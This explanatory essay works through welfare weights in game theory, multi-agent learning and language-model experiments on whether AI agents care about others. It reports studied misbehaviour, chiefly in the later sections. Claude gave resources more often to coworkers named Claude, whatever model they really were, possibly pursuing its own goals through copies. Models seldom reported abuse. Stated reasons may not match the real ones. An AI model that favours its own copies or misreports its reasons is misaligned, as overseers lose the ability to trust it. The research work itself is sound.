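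Suppose a rich woman gives every other person's welfare the same weight, w. If donating $100 lowers her own welfare by 1 unit and raises a poor person's by 100, her utility changes by −1 + 100w, so she donates only if w is above 0.01. A law that takes $100 from every rich citizen and gives it to the poor also lowers her welfare by 1 unit, but it helps ten million people, so she supports it if w is above roughly one billionth. If w is between these two thresholds, she can consistently vote for the tax and never give to charity.

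The same arithmetic applies to a machine with many users. If it puts a weight of 1 on its own task and 0.001 on each of a million people, a change that harms each of them by 1 counts as a loss of 1,000. But a weight large enough to protect a million people may give a single person almost no protection. If the machine could gain 1 on its task by harming one of them by 900, it would do so, since 1 − 0.001 × 900 = 0.1.

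### A weight in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player always does better by betraying. The table shows what happens when a player adds w times the other's payoff to their own.

| What the other player does | Value of cooperating | Value of betraying | Cooperating is better if |
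|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5 | w is above 2/3 |
| Betrays | 5w | 1 + w | w is above 1/4 |

Once the weight w exceeds two thirds, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Between a quarter and two thirds, the player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does. A moderate altruist with a weight of 0.5, for example, would cooperate with someone who always betrays, and would get nothing while the betrayer gets 5.

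Xu and colleagues apply the weight to the logarithms of the payoffs, which is the product rule in another form. Their formula needs positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each to get 6, 4, 2 and 1. Neither player now gains by abandoning mutual cooperation once the weight reaches ln(6/4)/ln(4/1), or about 0.29. With a weight of 0.5, a player would cooperate with a cooperator and betray a betrayer, the reverse of what happens with plain payoffs. Logarithms give most importance to losses for whoever would be left with least, which is the other player if she betrays a cooperator, but herself if she cooperates with a betrayer. The starting point of the scale matters again, because adding 10 to each payoff instead of 1 would raise the required weight to about 0.55. With plain payoffs, it stays at two thirds whatever we add.

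### Putting the weights into learning agents

A learning agent starts without knowing what its actions will lead to, so a welfare weight also affects what it learns. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, review early attempts to train agents with such weights. In 2017, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer replaced each agent's reward with a weighted sum of its own and others' rewards. They proved that this makes agents more likely to settle on the better outcome in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone.

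Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A selfish hunter should try for the stag only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. For a hunter who gives both payoffs equal weight, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. Agents that start by acting at random join in about half the time, so selfish agents tend to learn to catch hares and altruistic ones to hunt stags.

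In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues built Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion into learning agents. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues did the same with social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people prefer to balance their own outcomes against others'. They also studied groups of agents with different orientations.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used weights for a different purpose, to stop an agent from causing damage that its designers had forgotten to forbid. In their simulated workshop, agents make things such as boxes and bird houses, and they need the workshop's only key to enter the factory. One agent finishes its work before the others begin. Its reward is

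α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected value to others of the state it leaves behind

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else when α₂ is 0 and its own reward when α₁ is 0. Suppose putting the key back reduces the agent's reward by 2 and is worth 10 to the next worker. If α₁ is 1 and we ignore discounting, the agent puts the key back when α₂ is above 0.2. It needs the probabilities of the next worker's various needs, but not the worker's identity.

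The paper also describes variations. In one, a cautious agent considers only the possible needs that its actions would serve worst. Another compares the workshop with its starting state and gives the agent no credit for improvements, so the agent has a reason to avoid harm but not to help. Even this agent might cause some harm if it could do enough good to make up for it. The designers can also give each worker a separate coefficient, or have the agent consider only whoever would be worst off.

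When the worst-off rule is combined with separate coefficients, giving a worker a larger coefficient can make the agent less likely to help that worker. The agent multiplies each worker's expected reward by that worker's coefficient and tries to raise the smallest product. Suppose Ann expects 4 and Ben expects 5. With coefficients of 1, the agent helps Ann. If the designers double Ann's coefficient because they think she matters more, her product rises to 8 and the agent helps Ben instead.

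Another problem is that the agent counts its effects on others only when it finishes, so it may avoid finishing if it expects those effects to be bad. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if every step carries a penalty and it doesn't discount the future, provided some way of finishing exists.

### Cleaning the river

Researchers often test these ideas in Cleanup, a simulated world in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. The apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning earns nothing and takes agents away from the orchard, so each agent earns more if the others do the cleaning.

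Wei and colleagues gave two agents the flexible utility function that Andreoni and Miller had fitted to students' gifts. Its two parameters set the weight on the agent's own reward and how much the agent dislikes inequality. Wei and colleagues applied the function to the total reward each agent would collect in the rest of the game, because the agents pick apples at different times and comparing their rewards at any one moment would mean little. After a search, they chose a weight of 0.3 on an agent's own reward and 0.7 on the other's. With the inequality parameter they used, an agent values rewards of 9 for itself and 1 for the other at about 2.2, and rewards of 5 for itself and 4 for the other at about 4.3.

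They compared these agents with others that tried to maximise their own reward, that tried to maximise the average reward, or that disliked unequal rewards. They ran ten trials with each kind of agent in a hard version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time.

| What the agents maximised | Trials in which both cleaned | Total reward per 1,000 steps | How evenly they shared the cleaning (0 to 1) |
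|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair utility | 9 | 310 | 0.74 |
| Average reward | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Own reward | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 | 140 | 0.22 |

When the agents maximised average reward, one did all the cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples. Together they cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair agents, but with worse results.

Wei and colleagues also changed the two parameters separately. More altruism increased total cleaning, and more concern for equality led the agents to share it more evenly. But when nearly all the weight was on the other agent's reward, equality fell sharply. In a second game, Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents do best by picking slowly. The altruistic and fair agents earned 720, compared with 580 for those that maximised average reward. The comparison is limited because it involved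 only two agents and the researchers chose the parameters separately for each game. The agents also rarely punished free riders, which could matter in a group that included selfish agents.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in the game Cleanup to maximise either the sum of their expected rewards or the sum of the logarithms of those rewards. With the logarithmic objective, the agents picked about 120 apples per game by the end of training and divided them fairly evenly. With the plain sum, they picked about 40. Only two agents learned to pick apples, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was close to 0.8.

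The agents with the plain sum failed by their own standard, since the sum rule ranks 120 apples above 40. Xu and colleagues explain this as a learning problem, so the experiments don't show that maximising the total is bad for the total. If an agent cleans the river while six others are picking apples, its score rises whether or not the cleaning helped, so it learns little about the effect of its own actions. Logarithms reduce this interference because they divide each agent's gains by what that agent already expects. An extra apple counts for a half if its owner expects 2 apples and a twentieth if its owner expects 20.

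The agents with the logarithmic objective picked the most apples when they gave each other a weight of 0.7, and did worse with full weight. A somewhat selfish agent gets a clearer signal about what its own actions achieve. So the weight that works best in training need not match anyone's judgement of how much other people matter, and a designer who chooses the weight for performance still has to make that judgement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their methods settle on a stable result. They also note that apples were plentiful for seven agents and newer training methods might improve the results for the plain sum.

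### Training a chatbot to be kind to one person

A simpler approach is for a machine to adopt the aims of whoever it is dealing with. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, defines kindness as maximising the other party's reward and proposes training language models to do this. He worries that a chatbot trained in the usual way, to win approval from human raters, may only appear kind, especially if it also has drives of its own, such as curiosity or a wish for influence.

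In Hewson's method, the model first answers a message from Dana. It then predicts her reply, swaps the names in the conversation, and calculates the reward it would have received in her place. Training reinforces answers that lead to a high reward for Dana. The method assumes that she has the same goals as the model, which Hewson admits is far from true. If the model's reward comes from ratings of chatbot answers, the imagined Dana will score well when she writes like a good chatbot, whether or not she is better off. Hewson reports no experiments.

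He also recognises that the method leaves out everyone except Dana. Suppose she asks for help writing a cruel message to her sister, which would be worth 3 to Dana and −10 to the sister. If the model counts only Dana's reward, it helps. If it gives the sister a weight of w, the message is worth 3 − 10w, so it refuses when w is above 0.3. An agent that cares about more than one person has to compare their welfare, and Harsanyi's theorem leaves that comparison to the designer.

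### Counting the same pleasure twice

Suppose two parents each pay 2 for a toy that is worth 3 to their child. Each parent gives the child's welfare the same weight as their own and ignores the other parent's, and the child cares only about the toy. Buying it raises each parent's utility by 3 − 2 = 1 and the child's by 3, so all three want to buy it. But if we count only what each person gets or gives up, total welfare changes by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. *A gentle primer on caring* uses an example like this to show that an agreement everyone supports can reduce total welfare.

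A machine that adds up the family's utilities gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which counts the child's pleasure three times. Economists call this double counting. As with Ann's gift to Ben, whether it is a mistake depends on the motive. If seeing the child play gives each parent pleasure worth 3, the right total is 5. If the parents act only from duty, the child's pleasure should count only once, and the right total is −1.

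The problem arises because each parent ignores the other's payment. Both would refuse if each gave the other's loss a weight above a half, since at exactly a half the total is −2 + 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. They would also refuse if they cared less about the child, with a weight below two thirds. So more concern can lead to a worse total when people direct it at only some of those affected.

The primer gives several conditions that rule this out. If everyone involved is selfish, unanimous support means that nobody loses. If at least one person gives everyone equal weight, that person's support is enough, because she supports only what raises the total. An agreement between two people that affects nobody else is also safe if neither cares more about the other than about themselves, because whoever loses by it will agree only if the other gains at least as much. The primer suggests that more care probably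 improves outcomes overall, but leaves the question open.

Adding up full utilities can also put altruists at a disadvantage. Suppose Ann gives Ben's payoff a weight of 0.5 and Ben gives hers none. The sum of their utilities is Ann's payoff plus 1.5 times Ben's, so a machine that maximises it will favour Ben. One defence is that Ann also gets some of what she wants when Ben does well. But this method gives people a reason to become selfish, or to appear so, before the machine learns their preferences. Counting only each person's own payoff, with equal weights, avoids this.

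### Letting people decide about themselves

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives another argument for leaving concern for others out of the total. Suppose a million people each want Ben to give up sweets, and each would gain 0.001 units of utility if he did. Ben would lose 100. If society adds up everyone's full utilities, it finds a net gain of 1,000 − 100 = 900 and takes away his sweets.

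Mori proposes a condition called individual sovereignty. If two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. Mori also assumes that society and its members choose consistently between gambles, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that nobody cares whether their own good luck coincides with other people's. Mori proves that society must then maximise a weighted sum of what people's own outcomes are worth to them. People's concern for others can affect only the weights.

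The proof depends on how society treats gambles. Ben doesn't care how his luck is related to Ann's, and society must agree with him when only his outcome is at stake. The same is true of everyone else, so society's utility function splits into separate terms, one for each person's outcome. Each term must rank gambles about that outcome as the person does, so it must be that person's utility multiplied by a positive weight.

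This conflicts with Harsanyi's requirement that society respect unanimous preferences. If society gives equal weight to the parents and their child, it ranks buying the toy below not buying it, even though all three prefer buying it. Mori discusses a recent result by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio that starts from the opposite assumption, that social welfare rises whenever any person's full utility rises. People's concerns about others then almost entirely determine social welfare. In a large population, everyone else's opinions about Ben's sweets can easily outweigh his own.

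Mori also proposes a way to choose the weights for groups in which everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else and respects what each person wants for themselves. Each member puts a number on how one person's gains compare with another's, and the group uses the geometric mean of those numbers. For three people, that is the cube root of the product of the three numbers. With at least three people, this is the only method that meets three conditions: any preferences that all members share become the group's preferences, it makes no difference who holds which preferences, and a decision that affects only some people depends only on how members feel about those people.

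Suppose Ann gives everyone a weight of 1, while Ben and Carl each give themselves and Ann a weight of 1 but give each other only 1/8. Each person's social weight is the cube root of the product of the three weights they receive, so Ann's is 1, and Ben's and Carl's are each the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, which is 1/2. Now consider a policy that lowers Ann's welfare by 11 and raises Ben's and Carl's by 10 each. Ann supports it because −11 + 10 + 10 = 9, and Ben and Carl support it because −11 + 10 + 10/8 = 0.25. But the total using the social weights is −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so the policy is rejected even though all three people want it. With equal weights the total would rise by 9, but the low weights Ben and Carl give each other have halved the social weight of both.

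Mori recognises that these weights reproduce people's prejudices. Members of an unpopular group would count for less, while someone with a large family or many friends would count for more. Mori suggests that courts and constitutions may be needed to protect people from this. People would need similar protection from a machine whose welfare weights were learned from its users' attitudes.

### Can a weight express concern for a particular person?

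With equal weights, the total is the same whether Ann has 9 and Ben has 1 or the other way round. This impartiality is the main attraction of equal weights for a public service, but it seems far from how a mother regards her child. The primer describes a mother with unequal weights, one half for each of her children and one ten-thousandth for each stranger. If each stranger had as much to lose as the child, she would save one child rather than 4,999 strangers, but not rather than 5,001.

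A larger weight makes the mother favour her child, but it doesn't explain why she gives this child more weight. Her concern came from years with her daughter, whereas a household robot's extra weight on Dana would come from its designer, who could just as easily put it on Eve.

Impartialists reply that someone who gives everyone equal weight can still mourn each person individually. They can also defend special relationships. In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that people who want to do the most good should often concentrate on their family and friends, because those are the people they know best how to help. Suppose two parents each have ten hours, and each does 3 units of good per hour with her own child but 1 unit with the other's. Together they do 60 units of good by looking after their own children and 20 by swapping.

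The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that this kind of defence misses what matters in a relationship. If a man can save either his wife or a stranger, his wife might hope that he thinks only "it's my wife", and not also that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations. Peter Railton replied in 1984 that someone committed to doing the most good can still act from love, without calculating, as long as he would change how he lives if he came to believe that another way of life would do more good.

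The same reply could justify attaching a machine to one person. Suppose a care robot's help this afternoon is worth 10 to Dana and 11 to a stranger down the road. If the robot weights them equally and considers nothing else, it leaves Dana. But if being able to rely on the same robot is worth another 3 to her, it does more good by staying. An impartial designer might therefore assign a robot to each patient and program it to ignore small gains elsewhere. The robot would then stay with Dana through most such afternoons, but if the designer found a better way to assign the robots, it would have no reason to object to being moved to another patient, though Dana's daughter would.

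## Can behaviour show that an agent cares?

If Dana's care robot brings her a glass of water on a hot afternoon, it may be doing so because it gives weight to her welfare. Other explanations are possible, and under each one the robot would stop bringing her water in different circumstances.

| Why the robot brings water | When it should stop |
|---|---|
| It gives weight to Dana's welfare | More water would do her no good |
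| It follows a rule to offer water above 28 degrees | The temperature falls, however thirsty she is |
| It expects a good rating in return | Nobody will rate it |
| It imitates nurses in its training recordings | She needs something the nurses never did |
| Its training rewarded doing what people ask for | She says no, although she is dehydrated |

Dana learns nothing about which explanation is right from seeing the robot bring water once. She would have to change the circumstances and watch what it does, much as economists change who pays for a gift in the crowding-out test.

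### Raising the cost of helping

One way to test whether an agent cares is to change how much it has to give up to help. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) discusses a charity volunteer who wants to impress a date. If he goes home as soon as his date leaves, he was probably not there for the charity. If he stays on alone, he seems to have a better motive, unless he always finishes what he starts, no matter what he has to give up.

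Mao and colleagues therefore require two things before saying that one agent acts more morally than another. Its helping should decline less as the sacrifice required increases, and it should still respond sensibly to the sacrifice required when it does something morally neutral. The idea resembles a method for measuring motivation in animals, in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward (2, 4, 8, then 16) until it stops.

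Mao and colleagues tested the first criterion in a simulated orchard with two learning agents. The tall agent can pick any fruit and digest all of it, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds only three times in ten when it tries to pick fruit from a shrub. They counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. They put a strip of desert between the red and yellow fruit so that the tall agent had to go further out of its way to help. They trained the agents on strips up to 15 squares wide and tested them on strips up to 20.

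The tall agent's reward used Fehr and Schmidt's guilt parameter, β, which penalises it for being ahead. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. By the simple formula, these agents would, while ahead, give up to 3, 1 and 1/3 units respectively for each unit the short agent gained. Those figures don't apply exactly because they smoothed the rewards over time, but the agents' willingness to help followed the predicted order. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β helped most, and the one with the lowest stopped helping.

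The test therefore detected a difference in motivation that the researchers had built in. They didn't test the second criterion, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. The most helpful agent may simply be inflexible. Mao and colleagues doubt that any of the three would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

Persistence also doesn't distinguish concern from a strict rule, because a robot with a rule to help no matter what it loses would persist longest. An agent with a welfare weight should persist longer when it can do more good, so an experimenter could vary the benefit as well as the agent's loss and check whether the stopping point moves.

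### Separating concern from an agent's own tastes

Suppose Ann and Ben work in a restaurant kitchen, and Ann keeps making soup. Ben loves serving soup, so she may be doing it for him, or she may just enjoy making it. To test this, we can pair her with Carl, who gets nothing out of serving soup, and see whether she carries on.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed this idea into a way of estimating altruism from behaviour. They assume that each agent tries to maximise

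own reward + λ × the average of the others' own rewards

where λ is a welfare weight, which can be negative.

Suppose Ann's soup is worth 2 to Ben, and we estimate from how often she makes it with him that making it is worth 1 to her in total. She may get 1 from cooking and have a λ of 0, get nothing from cooking and have a λ of 0.5, or get 3 from cooking and have a λ of −1, so that she cooks in spite of Ben's pleasure. With Carl, only her own enjoyment counts, so making soup would be worth 1, 0 or 3 to her in the three cases, and we could tell from her choices which is right.

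The general problem is harder because the observer doesn't know what Ben and Carl want either, and has to estimate everyone's rewards and altruism together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees only one group can't fully recover the agents' own rewards, even if it knows how altruistic each agent is. But if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, the observer can work out everyone's altruism exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. The groups are different enough if Ann's partners behave differently in ways that change what her actions lead to, so replacing Ben with someone who behaves just like him wouldn't help.

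The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, that each has the same λ towards everybody, and that an agent's own reward depends only on its own action and the state of the world. It also assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium in which they choose better actions more often, though not always. The most accurate of the practical methods does not require this equilibrium. It first estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards that would make that behaviour nearly as good as possible.

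Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this method on randomly generated three-player games, with errors scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. The method inferred what each chef wanted from the chefs' behaviour, accurately enough to design a new partner with any chosen level of altruism. When the researchers used an older method with data from only one pair, making the new partner more altruistic did not help the chef it worked with, and sometimes made the chef worse off. The older method's estimates of what the chefs wanted were wrong, so the partner acted on a mistaken idea of what would help.

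The simulated agents in these tests had rewards of the assumed form, which real people and trained machines may not. The method can in principle distinguish a taste for the act of helping from concern about its result, because the taste would show up with every partner. But it can't distinguish concern from a rule to do whatever one's partner wants, since both give a positive λ. A single λ also can't describe someone who cares about Ben but not about Carl.

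### Language models in giving games

Researchers can give language models the tasks economists give students. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect, to divide 100 units of money with a stranger. It gave away 46.4 per cent on average, compared with the roughly 28 per cent they cite for people. These shares maximise ln(own) + w ln(other's) when the weight w is about 0.87 for the model and 0.39 for people.

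The model's generosity doesn't show that it cares more than people do. It can't spend the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away. Its training text probably included descriptions of how people are supposed to play such games. The amount it gave also depended heavily on one word of its instructions. It gave 49.1 per cent when Zhang and colleagues told it to be generous and 22.1 per cent when they told it to be selfish. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) likewise notes that slight changes in wording can significantly affect models' decisions.

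If the weight measured in a giving game reflects a real preference, it should help predict what a model does elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) checked this by giving models 15 standard tests of preferences and having them play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. In one game, players share a resource that can run out.

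Choices in such games are hard to interpret because an agent may care about others and still plan badly. Suppose two people fish the same lake, and taking an extra fish today is worth 1 to whoever takes it but leaves each of them 0.8 worse off next year. Someone who gives the other person's welfare a weight of 0.5 and thinks ahead leaves the fish, because 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. If she thinks only about today, she takes it, and so would a selfish person who thinks ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore jointly estimated what each model valued and how far its choices departed from those values because of habits such as ignoring later rounds or repeating its last move.

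The preferences the researchers measured in the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that the models treat other players with some regularity, which the usual giving tasks may miss. However, the researchers could change the models' priorities by telling them what sort of character to play. They tried 24 characters, and the estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions. A welfare weight estimated from these games may therefore reflect the character as much as the model.

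### How language models treat one another at work

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed models in situations closer to ordinary office work. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake and not for their usefulness. Nobody knows whether language models can benefit or be harmed, so the definition covers any recipient that might have welfare. The researchers work with Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the five models they tested.

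The researchers tested the model in seven settings. In one, an automated reviewer insults the code of an agent the model manages. In another, the model sees an agent on a shared message channel struggling with a mathematical proof. In a third, it has to design an experiment that could distress the model being tested, and in a fourth, it monitors a conversation in which one agent abuses another. In the other three, it has computing time or money that a coworker needs. Its instructions never ask it to look after the other agent.

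Averaged over all settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard 38 per cent of the time, and the other four models did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time, but the results differed greatly between settings. The table gives results as percentages and leaves out the experiment-design setting.

| What the model did | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
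| Comforted an insulted subordinate | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Comforted or praised a struggling peer | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Offered the peer practical help | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |
| Share of its own queued jobs given up | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Gave a coworker software-testing capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Gave a coworker purchasing funds | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Intervened against abuse | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |

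GPT-5.5 almost always shared its testing capacity but hardly ever shared its purchasing funds, although the two exchanges were similar. The capacity needed to run one and a half of its own batches of tests could run all twelve of the coworker's. Giving up one of its own six purchases would pay for all eight of the coworker's. If it counted every batch and every purchase equally, it should have shared in both cases if its weight on the coworker's work was above about an eighth, and in neither if the weight was lower.

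The instructions may explain the difference. The purchasing instructions told the model to complete its assigned task and warned that money it gave away would not be available for its own list, while the testing instructions gave it no such goal. Cassel and colleagues also varied Claude's role in the testing setting. Claude nearly always shared capacity when told that deciding how to share it was part of its job, and hardly ever did when made responsible only for its own service. Much of what looks like concern, or a lack of it, may therefore reflect how a model understands its duties.

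Kind words are also weak evidence of care. Across all five models, the managers comforted their insulted subordinates in 33 per cent of trials but reported the reviewer's conduct in only 4.4 per cent, although reporting it never stopped the work from being finished. In 91 per cent of the trials where they offered comfort, they also told the subordinate to ignore the remarks, so they may have been trying to keep the subordinate working. The researchers had also partly scripted the subordinates' distress by telling them that they were affected by how they were treated and should say so.

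An unhelpful model isn't necessarily indifferent. Grok never comforted the struggling peer, but it mostly got stuck posting in the message channel that it was idle. Cassel and colleagues classify this as a failure to engage, so we can't infer from it what Grok would have done if it had taken in the peer's messages.

### What changes how much Claude helps?

Cassel and colleagues tested Claude's behaviour by changing one feature of a situation at a time. In one test, Claude monitored a conversation in which one agent abused another, and the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. In three of the six conversations they tried, Claude always intervened when the number was 0 or 1, but it intervened 48 per cent of the time at 30 and only 18 per cent at 200. In the other three, it intervened at least 80 per cent of the time, however many conversations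 would go unreviewed.

Mao and colleagues took persistence as a sign of concern, but Cassel and colleagues think the decline in Claude's interventions could be reasonable. Unlike the tall agent in the orchard, Claude loses nothing by intervening. The loss falls on other conversations, where someone else may need help. An agent that added up everyone's welfare would also intervene less as the number of those conversations grew. The test measures how Claude weighs one possible beneficiary against many, but doesn't show what Claude itself would give up to help.

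In another test, Claude had about 12 minutes left, all of which it needed for its own task, when a message arrived from an agent working on a difficult proof. Cassel and colleagues wrote five versions of the message, in which the agent expressed increasing distress, and presented each one 150 times. Claude answered at most 1.3 per cent of the time when the agent expressed no, mild or moderate distress. It answered 94.7 per cent of the time when the agent had been stuck for hours and was frustrated, and every time when the agent was exhausted and demoralised.

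A welfare weight could produce such a jump, because an agent should start helping once the expected benefit outweighs what it gives up by helping. A rule triggered by certain words could also produce it. The messages also differ in how clearly the agent needs help. The mildly distressed agent thinks it has found a way forward and the moderately distressed one is regrouping, whereas the last two are stuck. Claude may have been responding to the need for help rather than the distress. It was also much less helpful in the full version of this setting, where it had to notice the messages itself. There it comforted or praised the struggling agent in 15 per cent of trials and offered practical help in 3 per cent.

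The clearest experiment tested whom Claude helps. In the purchasing setting, Claude gave more often to another copy of itself than to other models. Copies of Claude might have asked more persuasively, so Cassel and colleagues used both Claude and GPT-5.5 as the coworker and changed only the name that Claude saw.

| The coworker was really | Named as Claude | Named as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
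| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

When the names were swapped, Claude gave money to GPT-5.5, now named Claude, in 51 per cent of sessions and to a copy of itself, now named GPT-5.5, in 15 per cent. Overall, coworkers named Claude received money in 55 per cent of sessions and those named GPT-5.5 in 21 per cent, while the coworker's actual model made no significant difference. Across all seven settings, Claude showed regard for Claude models in 48 per cent of cases and for others in 36 per cent, but there was almost no gap when comforting a subordinate or a peer.

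Being misled by a name doesn't by itself show a lack of concern. A mother told that the wrong baby is hers will still love that baby. But her love would come from looking after the baby, while Claude had no history with either coworker and favoured a whole family of models. In some sessions, its reasoning suggested that two copies of itself weren't really competing, or that a copy could be trusted. Helping a copy for those reasons might be closer to pursuing its own goals through the copy than to caring about the copy.

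Claude also expressed more concern about experiments on larger models. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between size and expressed concern was 0.86 (1 would mean that the two always rose together). When the researchers asked Claude to make a false promise to a very small model, it reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". An agent that cares about welfare and thinks larger models are more likely to have any should behave this way. However, Claude also protected the test subjects more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research, even though this description didn't change what the subjects would go through.

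### Why the researchers claim only apparent regard

Cassel and colleagues call what they measured apparent welfare regard because they lack strong evidence that concern for the recipient caused the behaviour. Claude may instead have a general aversion to text that resembles distress, whether or not anyone is suffering. It may be following human manners, or extending to other agents the helpfulness that its developers trained it to show users. A model that shares resources may represent itself and the recipient as having the same goal, or as parts of one larger self.

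Asking the models wouldn't settle the matter. When the recipient was another Claude model, Claude acknowledged in about 10 per cent of transcripts that this had influenced it, denied it in 3 per cent, and did not mention the recipient's identity in most of the others. The researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning, so it may have considered the recipient's identity more often than these figures suggest. They also can't be sure that the reasons it gave were its actual reasons. The models may also have suspected that they were being tested, though they said so in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts.

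Cassel and colleagues also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kind treatment and finishing one's work, is good for language models. Experiments with people mostly avoid this difficulty. When the Red Cross buys books for a child who has lost her home, we can be fairly sure that the books do her some good. If the assumption about language models is wrong, a model that cared about others and understood their welfare better than the researchers do might score badly.

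### Can internal evidence settle it?

Researchers can inspect and alter a language model's internal activity in ways they could not with a person. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Llama model they had asked to divide money. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They then picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between when they had told the model to be generous and when they had told it to be selfish.

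To test whether these features affect giving or merely accompany it, the researchers told the model to be generous but set some of the features to the values they had under the selfish instruction. Changing the features that are most active during step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the same number of features chosen at random from those the researchers had not linked to any kind of task. They then combined the useful features into one adjustment that they could apply without telling the model to be generous or selfish. In a game where one player decides how much money to entrust to another, pushing the model in the generous direction raised its average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of its money, and pushing it in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The same adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to arithmetic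 puzzles.

This is better evidence than a count of gifts, because it identifies features inside the model that influence how it treats others across several games. But these features look more like a norm of fair division than concern for the other player. Those linked to fairness promote words such as "split" and "equal", and changing those linked to feelings had little effect. In the ultimatum game, adjusting the model towards generosity also raised the lowest offer it would accept. That fits the dislike of unequal shares described by Fehr and Schmidt better than a larger weight on the other player's payoff. The features were also found by telling the model what kind of person to be, so they may reflect how it plays a generous character.

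Other experiments suggest that neither altruism nor empathy is a single setting that a researcher could read off. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), pushing a model's internal activity in an altruistic direction made its words and choices more generous, but pushing it the other way did not reliably make the model more selfish. When the push was strong, the model's stated reasons sometimes no longer matched its choices. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that different aspects of empathy correspond to different, partly overlapping patterns of activity.

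In a more direct experiment, researchers could find the features that represent how well the recipient is doing and change them without changing the wording of the recipient's messages. If the model helps because certain words trigger a rule, its behaviour should stay the same. If it helps to win approval, it should respond more to changes in the features that represent being watched. Cassel and colleagues think such methods might measure genuine welfare regard, but they did not use them.

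Even a clear result would not by itself show that the model cares about the recipient. A fraudster who studies a retired woman for weeks also keeps track of how she is doing, and changing his beliefs about her would change what he does. Researchers would have to show that the model uses the information to make the recipient better off, even when it gains nothing by doing so, and they would still need to observe its behaviour to show this.
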